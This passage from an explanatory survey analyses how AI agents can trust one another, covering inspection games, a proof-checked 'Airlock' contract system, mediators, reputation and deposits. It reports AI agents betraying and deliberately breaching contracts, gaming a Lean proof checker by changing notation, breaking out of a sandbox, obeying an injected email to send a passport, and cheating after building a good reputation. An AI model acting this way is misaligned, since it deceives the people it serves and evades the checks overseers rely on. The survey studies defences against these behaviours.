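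The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Suppose both players start at θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time. A slight increase in my probability of cooperating costs me 1.5 per unit of probability, and a slight increase in my opponent's gains me 3.5. When I raise my number, my opponent's probability rises γ times as much as mine, so cooperating more pays if

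3.5γ > 1.5, that is, γ > 3/7

Selfish learning therefore leads away from cooperation when the coupling is below about 0.43, and towards it when the coupling is higher. Even with a higher coupling, cooperation isn't always stable. At 0.7, learning from this starting point leads towards cooperation, but a player who then lowered their number sharply could gain about 1, because the opponent would still cooperate most of the time.

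Todorov and colleagues also let small networks learn how strongly to respond. The networks reached cooperation when they started with a coupling of 1.5, but did not reliably reach it when they started with no response to either number. So being able to see each other's parameters is not enough if the agents haven't already learned to respond to what they see. The model also leaves out the difficulty of interpretation, because a higher number means more cooperation for both players, and nobody has such a number for a language model.

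### A trust game with one inspector

Real agents may have to pay for an inspection, and may decide that it isn't worth the money. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this with a story about Alice, who has $100,000 in savings. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take everything, including the profit. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant first, which tells her exactly what it will do. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

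| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the option to simulate, Bobble would earn more by betraying anyone who trusted it, so Alice would walk away and both would get nothing. Simulation can't solve this problem completely. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of simulating and trust blindly, and Bobble would then want to cheat. So in an equilibrium with trust, both have to be unpredictable.

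Let q be the probability that Bobble betrays. Blind trust earns Alice 25(1 − q) − 100q, and simulating earns her 25(1 − q) − 7. She is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − 7, so q = 0.07

Now let p be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 either way, while betrayal earns it 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is indifferent when

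150(1 − p) = 25, so p = 5/6

Bobble therefore betrays 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average Alice gains $16,250 (25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars) and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice loses her savings in only about 1.2% of cases, when Bobble betrays her and she hasn't run the simulation.

If the cost of simulation fell from 7 to 1, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying, but Bobble would betray only 1% of the time. In a second equilibrium, Bobble usually betrays and Alice, expecting this, walks away without simulating. Transparency therefore makes trust possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

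### Games in which inspection does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a cheap enough simulation can benefit both sides in any game where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated, apart from some special cases involving ties. In other games, simulation can leave both sides worse off. In one of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner then protects their share with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other partner won't risk guessing it, since a wrong guess means jail. With a cheap simulation, that partner could learn the password and take the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business. AI agents that hold passwords, trade secrets or their owners' negotiating limits would have the same reason to avoid full transparency.

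Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it. In another of their games, the player who can simulate would earn 2 without simulation and the opponent would earn 1. When simulation is free, the opponent can choose a move it would otherwise avoid, knowing the simulating player will see it and give way. The simulating player then earns 1 and the opponent earns 2.

The trust game also assumes that Alice learns exactly what the assistant will do. But an inspector without a language model's random seed learns only the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this can remove the benefit of simulation entirely. In their version, each side gains 20 if Bob's assistant cooperates. If it betrays Alice, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice also loses 2 if she runs a simulation. Bob could send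 an assistant that always cooperates, but Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob gains more from that one. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83.5%, where Alice gains only 0.2 on average by trusting the assistant. This is less than the 2 she loses by simulating it, so she has no reason to run the simulation, and without it she walks away.

Alice does better if she also has the option of trusting Bob only a little. Suppose she can put her money somewhere safer, where cooperation earns each side only 10 and betrayal costs her only 25. If she simulates Bob's robot and finds that it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she will choose this safer option, which is worse for Bob. He therefore keeps the rate just above 88%, where full trust is worth about 6 to her, enough to pay for the simulation. Learning only the probabilities can also help protect privacy.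 In the business example, a simulation that showed only that the partner picks passwords at random would not reveal the passwords.

### When the inspection can miss a betrayer

Kovařík and colleagues list two ways a simulation could mislead even a careful inspector. First, the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Second, the agent might be able to tell a simulation from reality. Their 2023 model leaves out both. The extension of the trust game below adds them. It is a new calculation, not one from their papers.

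Suppose a betrayer can escape notice in either of two ways. With probability s, someone has tampered with the machine, so that what Alice inspects isn't what will run. With probability m, the test misses the betrayer's intent even though the machine is genuine. If these failures are independent, the probability that an inspection catches a betrayer is

d = (1 − s)(1 − m)

Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so an honest assistant always passes. When Alice inspects, a betrayer now earns 150 with probability 1 − d. If she inspects with probability p, Bobble is indifferent when

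150(1 − pd) = 25, so p = 5/(6d)

A probability can't exceed 1, so d must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Below that, Bobble gains by betraying even if Alice inspects every time. Bobble would therefore always betray, and Alice would walk away.

Above the threshold, Alice compares blind trust, which still earns her 25 − 125q, with an inspection that lets some betrayers through:

25 − 125q = 25(1 − q) − 100q(1 − d) − 7, so q = 0.07/d

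Her average gain is 25 − 8.75/d. Setting d = 1 gives the original 7% and an average gain of 16.25. The next table shows the effect of eliminating tampering when the test of intent is fairly good and when it is mediocre. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, so trust is possible only where betrayal would earn it 25 or less.

| Test misses intent (m) | Undetected tampering (s) | Betrayers caught (d) | Bobble's earnings from betrayal if Alice always inspects | Outcome |
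|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 28.5 | No trust |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 15 | Trust possible: 7.8% betrayal, Alice gains about 15.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 55.5 | No trust |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 45 | No trust |

A fully verified machine is worth about $15,300 to Alice with the better test and nothing with the mediocre one. Verifying the machine and detecting intent are complements, so improving one is worth more when the other is reliable. Even if Alice knows exactly what program, chip and weights Bobble runs on, she can't trust Bobble if her test misses more than one betrayer in six. Likewise, a perfect test of intent is no use if more than one betrayer in six can swap the machine.

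Verification doesn't have to be perfect either. If m is 0.1, trust becomes possible once s falls to about 7%. Reducing s from there to zero would raise Alice's gain only from about 14.5 to 15.3. Most of the value comes from crossing the threshold, so eliminating the last few percent isn't worth much.

Even the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs, so a miss rate of 0.3 isn't especially pessimistic.

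### What the result depends on

The threshold of 5/6 depends on the stakes, since d must be at least 1 − (Bobble's earnings from cooperation)/(its earnings from betrayal). If Bobble could keep only 75 of the stolen 150, perhaps because moving stolen money is expensive, the threshold would fall to 2/3. Eliminating tampering would then make trust possible even with the mediocre test. An enforced contract could also lower the threshold by making betrayal less profitable. If betrayal instead paid 2,500, an inspection would have to catch at least 99% of betrayers. A truce in which one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating would be closer to this last case.

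The calculation also assumes that Bobble knows how good the inspection is and cheats as often as it can get away with. This fits an owner who gives an agent secret instructions better than it fits a model that acquired a bad goal in training, because nobody chose that goal in response to Alice's inspection. Suppose instead that a fixed 30% of assistants are treacherous. If Alice inspects every time, she gains 30d − 19.5 on average, a loss of 0.6 when d is 0.63 and a gain of 1.5 when d is 0.70. Under this assumption, eliminating tampering would make inspection just worthwhile even with the mediocre test. The two kinds of checking are still complements, because each percentage point off s adds more to d when m is small, but there is no longer a sharp threshold at 5/6.

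The benefit of preventing tampering also depends on whether the two failures are independent. They overlap if the owners who can tamper with a machine are the same ones whose agents can fool the test. In the extreme case, with s and m both 0.1, the same 10% of betrayers can do both. The inspection then catches the other 90%, and eliminating tampering doesn't raise that figure because the remaining 10% would still fool the test.

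Verifying the machine might also improve the test of intent. An inspector who knows that the weights are genuine can rerun real situations exactly and examine the activations. If this cut m from 0.3 to 0.15 while s fell to zero, d would rise from 0.63 to 0.85, just enough for trust. So far, white-box tools haven't reliably improved tests that much.

False alarms reduce what honest agents gain. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of betrayers but also rejects 20% of honest assistants, the rate at which Kabra and colleagues' detector flagged clean networks. Trust is still possible, but Bobble betrays 12.6% of the time and Alice's gain falls from about 15.3 to 9.2.

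In this game only Alice has anything to lose. Two agents keeping a truce need mutual assurance, meaning each has good grounds to expect the other to keep its side. Each then needs an inspection good enough for the stakes it faces, and a failure on either side can end the truce. If each also simulates the other, the simulations will again loop endlessly without a fix like Oesterheld's.

Finally, Alice has to know roughly what m is. To be 95% confident that her test misses no more than one betrayer in six, she would have to try it on at least 17 known betrayers and catch them all. Higher stakes would require a miss rate of no more than 1%, and she would then need about 300. These known betrayers would also have to resemble the agent she is dealing with, and models with planted goals may not.

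## Agreements that hold whatever the counterpart intends

Alice wouldn't need to test the assistant's intentions if it had no way to take her savings. People deal with strangers in much the same way. A landlord who knows nothing about a tenant's character takes a deposit, signs a lease and relies on the courts to enforce it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that contracts and the institutions behind them made it possible for people to cooperate without knowing each other's intentions.

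They also explain why ordinary contracts may not be enough for AI agents. The law doesn't generally treat an agent as a person liable for a breach, although its owner may be. Legal liability wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to care, and compensation can't undo some harms, such as a leaked passport. They therefore want to prevent breaches rather than punish them.

Experiments show that an unenforced promise can be a poor guide to what a language model will do. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models acted as customers and suppliers under plain-language contracts. Suppliers running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke their agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. When models played the customer, a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of their breaches as largely deliberate. The models kept breaking contracts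 even when the terms were easy to meet.

Rules that reward honesty work better on some models than on others. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy there, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close.

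Binding contracts greatly increase cooperation in games that enforce them automatically, but outside a game something else has to enforce them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without help and 0.80 when they could first agree on a contract that moved points between players depending on what each one did.

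### A proof with every action

Ciliberto and colleagues' answer is a program called the Airlock. The agent that does the work runs inside it, and can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one that books a hotel. The Airlock also holds whatever the agent might misuse, including money and documents. The two parties write a contract in a formal language. Its clauses state what must be true at every moment, and its goal states what counts as finishing the job. The Airlock then handles each action as follows:

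1. The agent picks a tool and an input, for example a hotel and a price.
2. The Airlock works out the exact statement that must be true for this action to be safe.
3. The agent supplies a proof of that statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

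Payment works the same way. The client deposits the fee in escrow with the Airlock before the work starts. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock can release the fee without asking the client again, so the client can't refuse to pay for finished work. If the deadline passes first, the client gets a refund.

The statement in step 2 has to allow for things the agent can't see and results it can't predict. Let v be what the agent sees, and let C(s) mean that the situation s obeys the clauses. Let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's description, the action could lead from s to s′, either at the end or on the way. The agent must prove that

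for every s that looks like v and satisfies C(s): at least one s′ has D(s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

Requiring at least one s′ excludes actions that the tool's description doesn't cover. Without this requirement, "every possible result is safe" would be true of such an action simply because the description lists no results for it.

The Airlock starts a contract only in a situation that obeys the clauses and allows only actions that keep obeying them, so the clauses hold throughout. This argument doesn't depend on why the agent chose an action. It also avoids much of the difficulty of proving things about networks, because the agent only has to prove that one payment it has already chosen stays within the budget.

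### A trip, a refused booking and an accepted one

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's model. The contract has three clauses:

- spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

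The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 in escrow for the agency. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so both sides agree at signing to accept the ratings of an "expert", in this case a particular AI model with a particular prompt.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert hasn't rated the Belvedere, so the statement that every booked hotel would have a rating of at least 7 is false, and no correct proof of it exists. The Airlock refuses the booking. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5.

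Next the agent tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book the first night for €900. The proof is now easy because the agent has spent nothing so far, €900 is less than the €2,000 budget, the rating is above 7, and the booking doesn't involve the passport. The Airlock makes the booking. A simpler safeguard that capped each night at €600 would also protect the budget, but it would refuse this booking even if the other two nights cost €500 each, for a total of €1,900.

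Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the agent tries to obey. The Airlock blocks the transfer because the address isn't the consulate's. It can do this without being able to detect that the email is an attack or that the agent was after a commission.

### What the parties still have to trust

The guarantee covers every possible agent, including a malicious one, but it rests on several assumptions about everything else:

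| What the parties rely on | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker | It accepts a false proof, or checks the wrong statement |
| The execution system | It carries out a different action from the one in the proof, or leaves the agent another way out |
| The hardware | A flawed or altered chip makes the software behave differently |
| The descriptions of the tools | A payment service charges a fee that its description leaves out |
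| The clauses | They allow something that the parties meant to forbid |

AI agents have caused another system that accepted Lean proofs to check the wrong statement. They changed the notation so that a difficult statement became a trivial one, then proved that. The Airlock avoids this by writing the statement itself. The parties can also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that only one has to be sound.

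To confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software, both parties use remote attestation, in which the processor reports which program it is running. This brings back the trust regress, because a chip with swapped cells might report the wrong program. The assumption of complete inspection removes that doubt, and it is more useful here than anywhere else. In the trust game, a genuine machine didn't help Alice when her test of intent was mediocre. The Airlock doesn't test intent. People wrote its program, so the parties can read it and prove things about it. Once they know the Airlock is running that program, the agency's model can remain opaque.

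Keeping the agent inside the Airlock may be the hardest part. The proof checker is small, but isolation also depends on the surrounding operating system and every tool the agent can call. An agent like those from OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face might find a way around the Airlock, and its proofs would then offer no protection.

Complete inspection also can't confirm that the tools' descriptions match the world. To protect the budget, the Airlock writes each payment's limit in a ledger before it tells the payment provider to pay. For every payment,

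amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ limit recorded

The charges can't exceed €2,000 if the recorded limits add up to no more than that and the provider respects them. Similarly, the Airlock can verify that a confirmation came from the hotel, but not that the hotel will keep the room. The family no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but it still has to trust companies outside the contract, relying on ordinary law and reputation.

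### Where a written contract runs out

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest that other AI agents could help draft clauses and look for absurd outcomes that the draft allows. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), however, language-model agents that negotiate their own contracts perform poorly in asymmetric settings. More capable agents should write better contracts and find proofs faster, but they will also be better at finding gaps in the clauses.

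With the hotel expert, the parties must again trust a trained model, though only to answer one kind of question from agreed evidence. But someone could write a hotel description to win a high rating rather than to inform. The agency knows the expert's model and prompt, so it could privately try thousands of descriptions on its own copy until one scored a 7. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing experts on misleading examples and limiting repeated requests, but they haven't measured how well this works.

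The clauses also apply only to what passes through the Airlock. If the agency already had a scan of the passport, the contract wouldn't stop it from using that scan. This matters more for a truce, because a counterpart could keep one copy of itself under contract and run another elsewhere. Enforcement would then require the Airlock to control every weapon or resource that could be used to break the truce, or the parties to be able to detect the ones it doesn't control.

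An agreement that works for its parties can still harm others. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that software agents can cheaply hold money in escrow or post bonds that they forfeit if they leave an agreement. These arrangements could hold together a cartel as easily as an honest partnership. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should require outside approval or disclosure, which only an institution with the authority to enforce such rules could impose.

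Open-ended cooperation is the hardest to enforce, because nobody has specified exactly what good faith requires. Two agents who plan to do research together for ten years can split the work into short contracts, each with its own goal, payment and deadline, so that neither risks much at once. This works when the cooperation can be divided, but not when one side must make a large and irreversible commitment before the other does.

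How well the system works in practice is also unknown. Ciliberto and colleagues proved their theorems and checked them in Lean, but they leave to future work whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether the contracts capture what people want. An agent that can't find a proof does nothing, which is harmless when booking hotels but could be dangerous in an emergency.

### Handing the decision to something both sides can read

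Two agents can also avoid judging each other's intentions by letting a simple program act for both. Tewolde and colleagues tested a version of this called mediation. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. A mediator could follow a public rule under which it cooperates for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and if only one does, it defects for that player.

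If the other player delegates to the mediator, delegating earns me 2, while refusing earns me at most 1 because the mediator defects against me. If the other player refuses, delegating has the same result as defecting myself, which is my best choice in that case. So I never do worse by delegating than by refusing, whatever the other player intends.

In the experiments, the models proposed mediators and voted on which to use. They averaged 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 1. The figure rose to 1.00 in a simulated population in which more successful models became more common. The main exception was GPT-4o, which averaged 0.24. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the better choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

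Reading the mediator's rule is enough only if the mediator controls the outcome. A program that announces a truce for two armies achieves little if the generals can ignore it. The parties therefore must hand over control of the relevant resources, as the family handed its passport to the Airlock. They must also be careful what they commit to, because commitments can make threats more credible too. Lin and colleagues point to research on commitments that provably leave no party worse off.

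A simple program can't handle situations that need judgement. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), people write strategies that everyone can read, and a language model adjudicates between them. This is more flexible than code, but the parties depend on how a trained model interprets the text.

The parties could also build a new agent together and let it decide for both. It would probably be a trained model too, so neither side could read its goals from its weights. But both would have seen its training data, its reward and every test, which they could not see by inspecting a finished model. Neither side could train it in private, which should make a hidden trigger harder to plant. Each would still have to check the other's contributions closely, since Baines and colleagues reversed a model's priorities by changing only 2% of its examples. The parties could then run the joint agent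 inside an Airlock, with clauses for what they can specify and the agent's judgement for the rest.

### What a record of good conduct shows

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured whether language models judge a stranger by its behavior over time. In her game, four agents are locked in a room and each holds one of four puzzles. To escape, one of them has to submit a password made from all four answers. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was right.

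Chen counted how often each model paid to check, with and without memory of earlier games. When the partner was always right, memory reduced checking by roughly 60 to 85% in four stronger models. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 4.9 to 1.3. Of two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini went from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Checking less also led to better scores. GPT-5.1 scored best in every version of the game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst, mostly because it kept checking until agents died because no one volunteered.

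When the partner made mistakes, the models generally became more cautious, and their trust returned more slowly than it had formed. Both the number and the timing of the mistakes mattered. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle, compared with 24% when the two failures were several games apart. A partner that wanted to cheat twice would therefore benefit from waiting between attempts.

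These results come from small samples and simple arithmetic puzzles. More importantly, the scripted partner had nothing to gain by being wrong, and the stakes never changed. The models were learning whether their partner was competent, which a good record can show fairly well. The results don't show whether a partner would stay loyal if betrayal became very profitable.

Tewolde and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a player could always expect 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 more rounds. Betraying a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately. If the partner then never cooperates again, the betrayer loses 1 point in each later round, or about 4 in total, so a selfish agent would cooperate. But if one round offered a gain of more than 4 points, the same agent would betray its partner. Until that round, its record would match that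 of an agent that would never betray anyone.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods, and only the seller knew a product's true quality. When ratings were the only safeguard, every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 23% showed an intention to earn a good reputation on small sales and cheat on large ones, which researchers call exploiting value imbalance. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite research in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

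About 63% of the simulated sellers also planned to return under a new identity after cheating. Complete inspection would help buyers detect this, because they could compare a newcomer's weights with those of sellers that had cheated before. It could also show that a seller with a good record still has the weights that earned it, but not how that seller would act when offered more than ever before.

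A deposit can cover part of that gap. In a second version of the market, sellers could guarantee a product by putting money in escrow, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged them. Selling a bad product as a good one earned $6, an honest sale of a good product earned $4, and the deposit was $8. If a buyer challenges with probability c, cheating on a guaranteed product earns 6 − 8c on average, which is less than 4 once c is above a quarter. With deposits, fake sales fell from about 46 per run to 14, and both buyers and honest trade did better. Under pressure from a price war, however, cheating was about as common with deposits as without them.

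Random audits follow similar arithmetic. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had a trading agent attach checkable claims to its proposals, including its intention and the risk involved, while a second agent audited some of them. Suppose that a successful lie gains the trader V and that getting caught costs it L. If lying and telling the truth take equal effort, lying doesn't pay when the chance of detection is at least

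V / (V + L)

If the trader gains V = 10 from an undetected lie and loses L = 30 when caught, catching a quarter of the lies is enough to deter lying. If the trader could gain 1,000 and still lose only 30, the auditor would have to catch 97%. To deter a party tempted by a decisive advantage, the penalty would have to be comparably large, and the advantage might let that party escape it.

The claims about intention are also harder to audit than the claims about risk. In Bańka and Chudziak's simulation, the software assigned the trader an intention, either to hedge or to speculate, so the trader's claim could be checked against it. An auditor of a real trained model could check the stated risk against the account, but would have no similar record of the model's intention.
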